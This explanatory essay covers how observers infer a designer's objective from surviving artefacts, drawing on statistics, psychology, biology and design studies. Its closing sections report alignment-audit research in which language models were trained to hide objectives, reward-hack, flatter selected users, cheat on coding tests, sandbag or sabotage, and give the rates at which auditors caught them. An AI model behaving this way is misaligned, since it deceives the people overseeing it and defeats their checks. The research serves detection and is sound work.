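It matters a great deal whether the tools came to the observer together. Suppose they came from three unconnected sources, each with its own 10 per cent chance of having kept only hunting tools. If a tenth of the output was for hunting, the probability that any one tool is a hunting tool is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.19, and the observer can multiply these probabilities to get the probability that all three are.

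| Hunting tools found | Bayes factor with random survival | With a 10% chance of one selective collector | With a separate 10% chance for each tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 146 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | just under 10 | about 21,000 |

Decay can select artefacts too. Suppose the hunting tools were stone and the rest were wood, and a stone tool was ten times as likely to survive. If a tenth of the workshop's output was for hunting, hunting tools would make up about 53 per cent of the survivors:

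(0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.53

Three hunting tools would then give a factor of only about 7. But this kind of decay doesn't limit how large the factor can get, because some wooden tools would still survive. Ten hunting tools and nothing else would give a factor of about 600.

If the observer knows exactly what a collector would keep, she can correct for it by dividing:

P(artefact | objective, frame) = P(artefact | objective) ÷ P(an artefact within the frame | objective)

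This division applies to any artefact within the frame, and any artefact outside it has a probability of zero. For the collector of hunting tools, the result is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 if a tenth of the output was for hunting, and 1 ÷ 1 if all of it was. Both equal 1, so the tools are not evidence for either possibility over the other.

### Whether people allow for selection

Brett Hayes, Danielle Navarro and other psychologists have tested whether people take the sampling frame into account. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (2019), Hayes, Banner and colleagues gave 100 students the same evidence but different explanations of how it was selected. The students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island, and saw 20 small birds that all had a fictional property called plaxium blood. Half learned that the expedition had sampled only small birds because time and resources were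 short, and the other half that it had sampled only animals that had tested positive for plaxium.

If the expedition took any animal that tested positive, the absence of owls and mice from the sample suggests that they don't have plaxium, but if it looked only at small birds, the absence of other animals is no evidence either way. The students then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium. Those who knew about the plaxium test gave lower estimates, as they should have, with a Bayes factor of about 14 in favour of a difference between the groups.

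Some of the students also saw five other animals that lacked plaxium, including an eagle and a frog. This greatly reduced the estimates of students who thought the expedition had sampled only small birds. There was little evidence that it changed the estimates of students who knew about the plaxium test, presumably because they had already drawn the same conclusion from the missing animals.

A second experiment, with 225 people online, replaced the birds with rocks on an imaginary planet. A robot had collected small rocks either because its claw was too small for larger ones or because its camera detected plaxium. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference to people's judgements about larger rocks. After six it did, with a Bayes factor of about 2,700, and after twelve the factor was above 10,000. Even if many larger rocks contained plaxium, a robot using the camera could easily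 collect two small rocks in a row by chance, but twelve would be much more surprising.

People were worse at allowing for how common things were. If large rocks are rare, a camera that detects plaxium will seldom photograph one, so their absence means less. Hayes and colleagues told some of 789 people that small rocks were much more common than large ones, and told the rest the opposite. They used this information, but did not clearly use it to explain why the robot had found only small rocks. Three similar experiments had essentially the same result. The predicted pattern appeared only in a final experiment with 423 people, which raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a screen to illustrate it. So people can combine the two kinds of information, but perhaps only when someone draws their attention to both.

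The participants' judgements also differed from the researchers' Bayesian model. If the expedition kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium, it may have rejected many small birds without it. The model accounts for these unseen birds, so it assigns a lower probability to small birds in general having plaxium. The participants seemed less likely to consider the unseen birds. Similarly, someone who sees a cabinet of successful designs may forget that the maker could have thrown away many failures.

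An observer sometimes learns how a collection was selected only after studying it. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) examined whether people can then revise their conclusions. In one experiment, 281 people saw small birds with plaxium and learned how a robot had collected them, either before or after seeing most of the birds. The timing made little difference. People who thought the robot took only small birds gave other animals and birds an average rating of 5.1 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.4 for those who thought it took only things with plaxium.

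In another experiment, 200 participants saw the birds, and Hayes and colleagues then told half of them that there had been a mix-up and the other robot had collected the birds. These participants based their judgements on the corrected explanation. An earlier study with imaginary rocks had found that explanations had much less effect if they came afterwards, and the researchers suspect that familiar animals made the task easier. The corrections were also unusually clear, with a quiz to check that everyone understood. A museum label that mentions a collector in passing would probably have less effect.

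Selection can make a collection more informative if the person who chose the items was trying to help. People are usually more willing to extend a property to a whole category if very different members share it, such as dogs and whales among mammals. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) found that this effect depends on people believing that a helpful person chose the examples. A curator who displays a spear, a sewing needle and a toy from one site may mean to show the range of what people made there. A curator of weapons would leave out the needle and the toy, however many were found at the site.

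### Fifteen-month-old infants

Even infants seem to take account of how someone chose a sample. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (2010), Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed infants of about 15 months a box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out up to three blue balls, squeezed each one to make it squeak, and then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, to see whether the infant would squeeze it.

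If the box is mostly yellow, three blue balls in a row suggest that the experimenter chose them on purpose, perhaps because only the blue ones squeak. If it is mostly blue, she could easily have taken three without choosing. In the researchers' model, α is the prior probability that she picks only from balls that squeak, and β is the proportion of blue balls in the box. After n blue balls, the Bayes factor for "only blue balls squeak" over "all balls squeak" is:

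(1 − α) + α ÷ βⁿ

If all the balls squeak, the probability that the experimenter picks n blue ones is βⁿ however she picks them. If only the blue ones squeak, the probability is 1 when she picks from the balls that squeak and βⁿ when she picks from the whole box. The formula takes the average of 1 and βⁿ, with weight α on 1 and 1 − α on βⁿ, and divides it by βⁿ. The researchers set α to 0.5 in most conditions, to 0 when the experimenter shook the balls out of the box, and to 1 when she searched carefully for each ball and smiled when she found it.

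| Box and action | Bayes factor for "only blue balls squeak" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue, three balls taken | 1.7 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow, one ball taken | 2.5 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow, two balls taken | 8.5 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow, three balls taken | 32.5 | 33% and 38% in two groups |
| Mostly yellow, three balls shaken out | 1 | 76% |
| Mostly blue, three balls carefully chosen | 2.4 | 73% |

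Infants who saw three balls fall out of the mostly yellow box were about twice as likely to squeeze the yellow ball as those who saw the experimenter take them, although both groups had the same evidence about squeaking. In another group, the experimenter took one ball from the mostly yellow box and squeezed it six times. Again 82 per cent of the infants squeezed the yellow ball, so boredom with squeaking does not explain why so few did when the experimenter took three balls.

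Each group contained only 15 to 17 infants, so one infant changes a percentage by about six points. The result for two balls did not differ significantly from the results for three, and Gweon and colleagues call the evidence for a gradual change suggestive.

*The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) criticises the model rather than the experiment. The model assumes that infants consider two ideas about which balls squeak and two about how the experimenter picked the blue ones. Davis and Marcus see no principled reason to leave out others, such as ideas about how she picked the yellow ball, and they count 43 distinct combinations. For example, an infant who did not realise that the demonstration had ended might expect her to pick the yellow ball in the same way. The experiment is still evidence that infants respond to how someone chose a sample,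 but it doesn't establish that they calculate anything like the figures in the table.

The infants' problem looks like that of the hunting tools, but random selection has the opposite effect. Blue balls that fall out of a box at random are no evidence about whether yellow ones squeak, while tools that survive at random are strong evidence about what a workshop made. The size principle accounts for both results, because a sample helps when it comes from the set the observer wants to learn about. For the infants, that set is the balls that squeak, and for someone studying the tools, it is everything the workshop produced.

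The infants' evidence also has no upper limit. With α at 0.5, six blue balls from a large box of mostly yellow balls would give a factor of about 2,000. Drawing at random would rarely produce six blue balls, so the sample makes deliberate choice more probable. The collector sets a limit because he would produce hunting tools every time, so the tools can never be evidence against a collector.

### Confidence from small samples

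According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample will probably resemble the population it came from. People often expect the same of small samples, and in 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman jokingly called this belief the law of small numbers. They asked 84 psychologists to imagine that an experiment with 20 people had given a statistically significant result, with a test score of 2.23, and to estimate how likely another experiment with ten people was to give a significant result by itself.

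The typical answer was 85 per cent, but a reasonable estimate is about 48. If the effect were exactly as large as it had seemed, the expected score with half as many people would be:

2.23 ÷ √2 ≈ 1.58

The new result had to reach 1.65 to count as significant, so it would fall short slightly more than half the time. Only nine of the psychologists gave an answer between 40 and 60 per cent.

Dale Griffin and Tversky suggested in 1992 that this happens because people judge evidence mainly by its *strength*, meaning how extreme it is, and give too little attention to its *weight*, such as how much of it there is. A warm letter of recommendation is strong evidence in this sense, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate.

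Griffin and Tversky asked students about a coin that lands on one side 60 per cent of the time when someone spins it, though nobody knows which side. The odds that it favours heads depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been:

odds = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(heads − tails)

Five heads and no tails give the same odds as 19 heads and 14 tails, so either result should make a person 88 per cent sure. But the students were typically more than 90 per cent sure in the first case and only about 60 per cent sure in the second. After three heads and no tails, they were typically 85 per cent sure when they should have been 77 per cent sure.

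Observers are likely to be too confident about a collection of three hunting tools because it resembles three heads in a row, but the small number of tools isn't the reason to doubt the conclusion. If tools survive at random, three hunting tools favour one workshop over the other by a factor of 1,000, because that workshop would always produce a hunting tool and the other would do so only one time in ten. Three heads favour one coin over the other by a factor of just 3.4, because the two possible coins behave much more alike. How much confidence a given number of observations supports depends on how far the predictions differ and whether the observer correctly understands how the evidence reached her.

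If an observer is wrong about how the artefacts survived, more evidence can make her conclusion less accurate. Suppose a workshop made all kinds of tools and a collector kept only those for hunting, but the observer assumes the tools survived at random. If each tool multiplies her odds that the workshop made only hunting tools by ten, six tools will take her from even odds to 99.9999 per cent confidence in a false conclusion. A wrong model of how the designer behaves can mislead her in the same way.

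She can also become certain of a wrong answer when there has been no selection at all. Suppose 60 per cent of a workshop's tools were for hunting, but the observer considers only two possibilities, 10 per cent and 90 per cent. Each hunting tool favours 90 per cent by a factor of 9, and every other tool favours 10 per cent by the same factor. If she finds 50 tools, of which 30 are for hunting, the Bayes factor for 90 per cent is:

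9³⁰ ÷ 9²⁰ = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described how, as evidence accumulates, the posterior usually concentrates on whichever candidates come closest to predicting it, even if all of them are wrong. Here the observer could notice the problem, because her favoured hypothesis predicts about 45 hunting tools and she has 30. She would have no such warning with the selective collector, because every tool he kept would fit her hypothesis perfectly.

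### Reading an animal's tasks from its traits

Biologists have faced these problems when trying to infer what natural selection has optimised. In 2012 Oren Shoval and colleagues proposed that the shape of a cloud of data can show how many tasks an organism's traits have to serve. *ParTIpy*, which presents software for the method, gives the example of Darwin's finches, whose beaks cannot be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking up insects.

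Suppose a biologist measures the beak length and depth of each species and plots each species as a point. One point on the plot would be the best beak for seeds and another the best for insects, and a beak performs worse at each task the further it is from that task's best point. Any beak off the straight line between these two best points could improve at both tasks by moving to the nearest point on the line. A beak on the line can improve at one task only by getting worse at the other, a compromise economists call *Pareto optimal*. If selection has removed every beak that could have improved at both tasks, the remaining species will lie along the line.

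With three tasks, the species should fill a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* points out that researchers can look for these shapes without knowing any of the tasks. They fit a triangle to the data and examine the animals nearest each corner. If the birds at one corner all crack seeds, cracking seeds is probably one of the tasks. This resembles Dennett's search for what an artefact does best, except that the data are supposed to show how many purposes to look for.

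In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), Sun and Zhang applied the method to real and simulated data on traits that evolution had not optimised, and found extremely high rates of false detection. They attributed these to the relationships between the organisms and to researchers' freedom in analysing the data. They argued that nearly all the results obtained with the method are in doubt because these problems are almost universal.

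Shared ancestry alone could produce a triangle. Imagine 300 species that descend from three ancestors, with 100 in each family. If members of a family still resemble their ancestor, the plot will show three clusters, and a triangle will fit neatly around them even if selection had nothing to do with it. The usual test compares this fit with the fit to shuffled data, which mixes traits from different species. But shuffling also breaks up the families, so the real data can fit a triangle better than the shuffled data just because the species are related. For this test, the 300 species may provide little more than three independent observations.

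A researcher who can choose which traits to include, how to scale them and how many corners to look for has many chances to find a triangle by accident. Comparing the Antikythera mechanism's gears with many astronomical periods raises the chance of an accidental match in the same way.

The method's developers rejected the criticism. They introduced a way to control for relationships between species and said that published results held up under it. They also said that researchers had checked whether their choices in preparing the data affected the outcome. *ParTIpy* shows that people still use and develop the method. The disagreement is about how often triangles appear when nothing has been optimised, which determines how strongly a triangle suggests optimisation.

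Suppose a real trade-off would produce a convincing triangle 90 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor would be 18 if other causes produced one 5 per cent of the time, but only 1.5 if they did so 60 per cent of the time. A biologist can't tell from the triangle which figure applies. She has to find out from species or simulations that she knows had no trade-off, just as Moore and Perston found out how often random flaking produces a handaxe.

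### Ways to avoid false certainty

An observer who distrusts her model can discount the evidence by raising every likelihood to a power between zero and one before she applies Bayes' rule. With a power of one half, the three hunting tools give a factor of √1,000, or about 32, instead of 1,000. This counts each tool as half an observation, which is exactly right if the tools come in matching pairs and the second tool in each pair adds no information. For the related species in the triangle example, the power would have to be much smaller.

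A fixed discount does not deal with the collector, however. Six hunting tools with a power of one half still give a factor of 1,000, although a 10 per cent chance of selection should limit it to 10. The statisticians Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson have proposed a power that gets smaller as the evidence accumulates:

power = a ÷ (a + number of observations)

Here a is how many observations' worth of trust to place in the model. If the observer sets it to 1, three hunting tools give a factor of 1,000^(1/4), or about 5.6, and no number of them can bring it above 10. This matches the limit that the collector imposed, but only because the observer chose a suitable value of a. She cannot learn that value from the tools, so she still needs some idea of how wrong her model might be. If she can describe the likely problem, as with the collector, it is better to include it in the calculation, because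 then she will also know what evidence would resolve it.

She could also set aside some probability for explanations she has not thought of. Suppose she gives 45 per cent to a workshop that made only hunting tools, 45 per cent to one where they were a tenth of the output, and 10 per cent to something else. Nobody can say how probable the three tools are under an unknown explanation, but the probability must lie between zero and one. At zero, she should be 99.9 per cent sure that the workshop made only hunting tools. At one, the figure is:

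0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.00045 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

Her conclusion therefore depends on how much she trusts the list, and more tools of the same kind would barely narrow the gap between 82 and 99.9 per cent. The size of the reserve is largely a guess, but the calculation keeps her from claiming near certainty just because she could think of only two explanations. It also gives her a reason to look for a third when both fit badly, as they did when 60 per cent of the tools were for hunting.

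Predicting artefacts she has not yet seen is a stronger check, as when the students in Yudkowsky's story predicted the hidden rows of a message. But the new artefacts have to be collected in a different way from the first ones. If a collector kept only hunting tools, and she holds some back and predicts that they will be for hunting, she will be right every time, whatever else the workshop made. A biologist who fits a triangle to half of the species in three families and tests it on the other half will have the same false success.

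Suppose the observer instead goes to the workshop and keeps the first tool she digs up, whatever it is. If it is a hunting tool, the Bayes factor rises from about 10 to about 99, whereas a fourth hunting tool from the old collection would have left it just below 10. If it is a hide scraper, the workshop did not make only hunting tools. The site has its own sampling frame, since customers would have taken the good tools and left the broken and unfinished ones. But even a half-made scraper is evidence that someone there was making scrapers.

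## How well observers do when the true objective is known

Researchers can check an inference about a designer's objective only if they already know the objective, for example because they told the designers what to aim for or trained a machine to pursue it. An observer who digs at the workshop can learn more about what it made, but nobody is left to confirm what its owner wanted. The organisers of the decoding contests did know the answers, but contestants mostly had to recover a rule or a message rather than an aim.

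The results depend heavily on what the researchers tell the observer beforehand. Picking the right objective from a list of two is much easier than thinking of it unaided. In some of the experiments, the researchers also ask a different question, such as whether one designer copied another.

### Judging whether a design was copied

If a designer copied a design, the objective behind it may not have been his own. In *Intuitive archeology* (2018), Schachner, Brady and colleagues showed 48 students pairs of toy train tracks, each joining two houses on a small grid, and asked whether one builder had copied the other.

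The students could have judged copying by how alike the tracks looked. A Bayesian observer would also consider how likely two people were to build the same track independently. If there is an obvious short route and both builders want a quick journey, they will probably both choose it, so a match is weak evidence of copying. Copying is a much better explanation when both tracks follow the same roundabout route.

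The students' answers followed the Bayesian pattern. When the two tracks were identical, they inferred copying 84 per cent of the time for the least efficient tracks but only 32 per cent for the most efficient. When the researchers put a barrier on the board that made one winding track the shortest possible route, the figure for that track fell from 83 to 56 per cent. For identical, highly efficient tracks, the students inferred copying 46 per cent of the time when they knew the builders were just having fun, but only 8 per cent when they knew the builders wanted to reach their destination quickly. Across the main set of track pairs, a Bayesian model accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the students' answers, compared with 69 per cent for a rule based on similarity alone.

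A year later Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner, in *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, tried a different task with 108 adults. Two people had each joined a handle to a rod to make a tool that could reach a button inside a box. One box had a round hole that any of the rods would fit, and the other had a star-shaped hole that only one would fit. If both people chose the same rod, the probability of copying is:

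P(copied | same rod) = P(copied) × 0.9 ÷ [P(copied) × 0.9 + (1 − P(copied)) ÷ R]

Here R is the number of rods that would work, and 0.9 is the chance that someone who means to copy picks the right rod. With a prior of 0.09, the value that best fitted the participants' answers, the formula gives:

| Rods that would work | Chance of an accidental match | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
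| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 8% |

When only one rod is usable, the match is no evidence of copying. The last figure is slightly below the prior because a copier occasionally picks the wrong rod, while someone working alone has to pick the right one.

People took this into account. When the rods matched, they inferred copying 53 per cent of the time for the round hole and 22 per cent for the star-shaped one. When the handles matched, the shape of the hole correctly made no difference to their judgements, since every handle worked with both boxes. But people gave the handles too little weight. With ten rods and ten handles to choose from, 56 per cent inferred copying when only the rods matched and 17 per cent when only the handles did, although the two matches were equally unlikely to happen by chance.

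In 2020, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues found a similar pattern in children (*Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*). In their first experiment, 52 children aged seven to nine judged whether puppets had copied the design of train tracks, which were supposedly built to get a train home as fast as possible. The children inferred copying 33 per cent of the time for efficient tracks and 67 per cent of the time for inefficient ones.

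In the second experiment, 160 children aged four and five built a tool for one of the two boxes, and a puppet with the same pieces then built an identical tool. When all ten rods fitted the hole, 69 per cent of the children said the puppet had copied them, compared with 40 per cent when only the star-shaped rod fitted.

None of these experiments measured how often people are right. The researchers chose the pairs of tracks and tools for the experiment, so there was no real history of copying to check the adults' answers against. The children who denied that the puppet had copied them when only one rod fitted were reasoning well, because a puppet working alone would also have chosen that rod. One could still say that the puppet always copied and that these children were wrong, because the researchers made it match the child every time.

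The participants also knew in advance what the builders wanted, whether a quick route or a tool that could reach the button. They used that objective to work out where the design came from, whereas an archaeologist has to infer the objective from the design. The experiments are good evidence that people allow for constraints on a designer, but not that they can work out an unknown objective.

### Choosing a goal from a list

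In 2025, Guy Davidson, Todd and colleagues tested the inference of objectives more directly in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. They asked people to invent goals for a computer game in which the player launches a ball among bins, portals and conveyor belts. One person awarded ten points for landing the ball in the top bin, five for getting it over the conveyor belts without touching a portal, and minus five for hitting a portal. The players then recorded at least six shots while pursuing their own goals, so the researchers knew what each player was trying to do.

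A program inferred each player's goal from that player's shots and a list of two to eight goals that people had invented for the same layout, always including the right one. For each goal, it simulated all 36,000 combinations of power and angle and calculated how many points each would score. It blurred the scores slightly so that a near miss earned some credit, then applied the Boltzmann formula. It treated all the goals as equally likely beforehand and chose the one that gave the player's shots the highest combined probability.

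The program did substantially better than chance at every list length, from two goals (where chance is 50 per cent) to eight (12.5 per cent). Davidson and colleagues still describe it as far from perfect.

A single shot was weak evidence. Under the player's real goal, the program gave a typical shot about 2.4 times the probability it would have under random shooting. Six such shots give a Bayes factor of 2.4⁶, or about 190, for that goal over random shooting. The factor between two goals would often be much smaller, because a shot that lands in the top bin may score well under both.

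This program could simulate the game exactly, and it had a record of what the player did. The researchers had also translated every player's scoring rules into code. An archaeologist has much less to work with, often only an object found long after its makers stopped using it.

### Inferring designers' aims from the results

Law, Kwatra and colleagues (2020), in *Design Intention Inference for Virtual Co-Design Agents*, came closer to the archaeologist's problem, because their program used only the results of people's designs. Four members of the research team divided the American state of Wisconsin into voting districts on a computer map. Each of them worked on seven briefs, which covered every combination of one or more of these aims:

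- to give the districts equal populations
- to waste as few votes as possible
- to make the districts compact

For each version of the map, the program received only three numbers, which measured how well the districts met the three aims. It used 20 successive versions at a time to predict which of the seven briefs the designer was following.

| Guesses allowed | Program correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
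| 1 | 31.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 42.9% |

The program's first guess was right more than twice as often as chance, but it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, even with a complete list of the briefs. Many of the wrong guesses were partly right. When a designer had all three aims and the program got the brief wrong, it named two of the three in 72 per cent of cases.

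Law and colleagues were more hopeful about identifying the aims one at a time. Of the aims their program attributed to designers, 74 per cent were correct, and it detected 70 per cent of the aims that designers had. But each aim appears in four of the seven briefs, so a program that always attributed all three would be right 57 per cent of the time and would never miss one. It would score 0.73 on the measure Law and colleagues use to combine the two figures, slightly more than their program's 0.72.

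The program had learned from simulated designers, which usually made the best available change to the map and sometimes a random one. It identified the briefs of simulated designers 94.5 per cent of the time, even in examples it had not learned from, but those of people only 31.3 per cent of the time. This drop illustrates misspecification. A person might accept a worse map for a while to try out an idea, but the simulated designers did not plan ahead in this way.

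People also tended to produce more equal populations, while the simulated designers wasted fewer votes and drew more compact districts. Law and colleagues allowed for this by measuring each group's results against its own average. When they measured the people's results against the simulated designers' average instead, the program detected 92 per cent of the designers' aims to equalise populations, but only 44 per cent of their aims to save votes and 46 per cent of their aims to make districts compact. It also detected an aim to equalise populations more often where there was none, in effect because it counted people's skill at equalising populations as evidence of that aim.

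This is the problem of separating objectives from abilities, and the researchers could see it only because they knew the briefs. Their correction relied on the results of other people's designs, which an observer with a few unfamiliar artefacts would not have. The test was also small, and all four designers belonged to the research team.

### Finding an objective planted in a language model

Researchers can also plant an objective in a *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, and ask others to find it. The artefacts are the model's answers, and the model counts as their designer because its training has shaped which answers it tends to produce. Researchers call this kind of investigation an *alignment audit*.

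In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and to conceal it when questioned. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams who investigated the model without knowing the objective found it.

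Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot take the test again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes an automated investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The investigator was built on a language model and can start afresh as often as researchers like. It could question the model from the original test, search its training data, and use *interpretability* tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. In one example, it used these tools and found signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning that model.

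The investigator found the planted objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often because it had become fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, only four would have been needed for a 43 per cent chance that at least one succeeded:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

So either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the right answer was hard to tell from the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the investigator, so the results may look better than they would for an unfamiliar model.

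Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. An investigator who can search the training data has an unusual kind of background information, because it shows what the model learned from.

### Outputs and internal activity compared

In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the copies not to reveal the behaviour, which made 56 models in all.

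Many of these are habits rather than objectives. For example, a model may become more enthusiastic without any further aim. But the set also includes a model whose hidden objective is to make users attached to it, and which steers conversations toward that end.

An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told there was a planted behaviour to find but had no list of candidates. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could use only ordinary conversation.

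The most useful additional tools worked with the model's outputs alone. One had the model continue plain text outside the usual conversation format. Another made it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its reply. These tools helped a great deal when a second language model supplied a wide variety of inputs, but not when the investigator had to think of its own, partly because it often failed to use the tools.

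| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied inputs supplied | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied inputs supplied | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, with varied inputs supplied | 51.6% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Someone who knew the 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71 per cent of the time without looking at the model. Even the best tool succeeded less often than that. The programs that identified voting briefs and game goals had a list of candidates, so their success rates are not comparable with the tools'.

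Access to the models' internal activity helped with only some of them. For models made using documents and the weaker training against disclosure, the five tools that gave this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models made using conversations and the weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. For models given the stronger training, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

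One reason is that an investigator can fail to interpret the evidence it has. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. An interpretability tool detected activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools produced false leads. For example, when the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often reported faults it did not have.

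For a few behaviours, the investigator's success depended largely on one tool. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, because it had no reason to claim to work there. The tool had a model write the user's messages, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With the tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

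In this example, the outputs revealed something about the training data. That may also be why continuing plain text worked so well on models trained on documents. It led to success in 87 per cent of attempts with the weaker training against disclosure and 83 per cent with the stronger. This helps to reconcile the results with Anthropic's earlier finding, because Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator could not search the training data directly, which gave an advantage to the tools that came closest to recovering those data.

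Outputs may not always be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who had only the models' outputs could not identify models that deliberately did badly in tests. Such a model's outputs may look much like those of a less able one, so here too an observer has to separate objectives from abilities.

### Recovering a reward function from a model's answers

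The investigators described their findings in words. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a model's reward function from its outputs. They trained language models to write less offensive text, with an existing offensive-language detector providing the reward, and compared the inferred reward with the original.

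For each prompt, the observer has one continuation from the model before this training and one from the model after it. The method assumes that the trained model's continuation is probably the preferred one, with the probability given by the Boltzmann formula for two options. The reward is a weighted sum of numbers that represent the text, and the prior gives more probability to weights near zero. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior over the weights with a bell-shaped distribution.

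The inferred reward ranked the new continuation above the old one in 75 per cent of pairs for a model with about a billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for one with about eight billion, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In a similar test with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models. Some of the pairs the method got wrong may have had no clear right answer, because a model can continue a harmless prompt harmlessly both before and after training.

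Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model with the inferred rewards. Rewards inferred after two or more of the five batches of data reduced offensive language about as much as the true reward did. With the reward inferred from the first batch alone, the model began to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are inoffensive but useless. An inferred objective can therefore fit the evidence reasonably well and still produce very poor results when a machine is trained to pursue it, as Skalse and Abate's work would suggest.

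The posterior became much narrower when the program processed the data in five rounds instead of one. The program ranked about the same share of pairs correctly, 75 per cent with five rounds and 76 per cent with one, though it became somewhat better at recognising individual offensive texts. An observer whose posterior narrows as evidence accumulates therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the inferred reward has become much more accurate.

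Bou and colleagues also used the uncertainty in the inferred reward to identify texts whose prompts they had altered by adding irrelevant keywords. The variance of the inferred reward was higher for a text with keywords than for one without in about 87 per cent of comparisons, while the average inferred reward was higher in only 63 to 71 per cent.

The observer in this study had a major advantage, because she could compare what the same model wrote before and after training. For an equivalent comparison, an archaeologist would need a workshop's products from before and after a new owner took over, with every customer placing the same order twice. The method also produces a set of weights, not a description such as "avoid offensive language". Bou and colleagues could recognise what they had recovered because they knew the true reward.

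### How far planted objectives resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. They planted each behaviour with a narrow set of examples, and Minder and colleagues showed that such training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops more gradually may not leave such a clear trace. The models also played a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Anthropic similarly says planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

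The difficulty also depends on how a model was trained to hide its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with models trained on documents and with the weaker method of discouraging disclosure, but only 22 per cent of the time with models trained on conversations and with the stronger method. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble more.

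This makes it hard to know what to conclude when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such an objective 87 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to:

(0.1 × 0.13) ÷ (0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9) ≈ 0.014

If the audit would succeed only 22 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 8 per cent. Both success rates come from models with the same 14 behaviours, so the difference is due to the tools and the training, not to the behaviours themselves.

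False alarms matter too, because an auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in their test. A person working with an automated investigator identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage.

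One of Anthropic's automated investigators found seven of ten planted behaviours in a test, although a person had to read many of its transcripts to pick them out. Anthropic also used it to examine the Claude 4 models, in which nobody had planted anything, and it found some unexpected tendencies, including one that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. There is no list of Claude 4's real tendencies, so nobody can say what share of them the investigator found.
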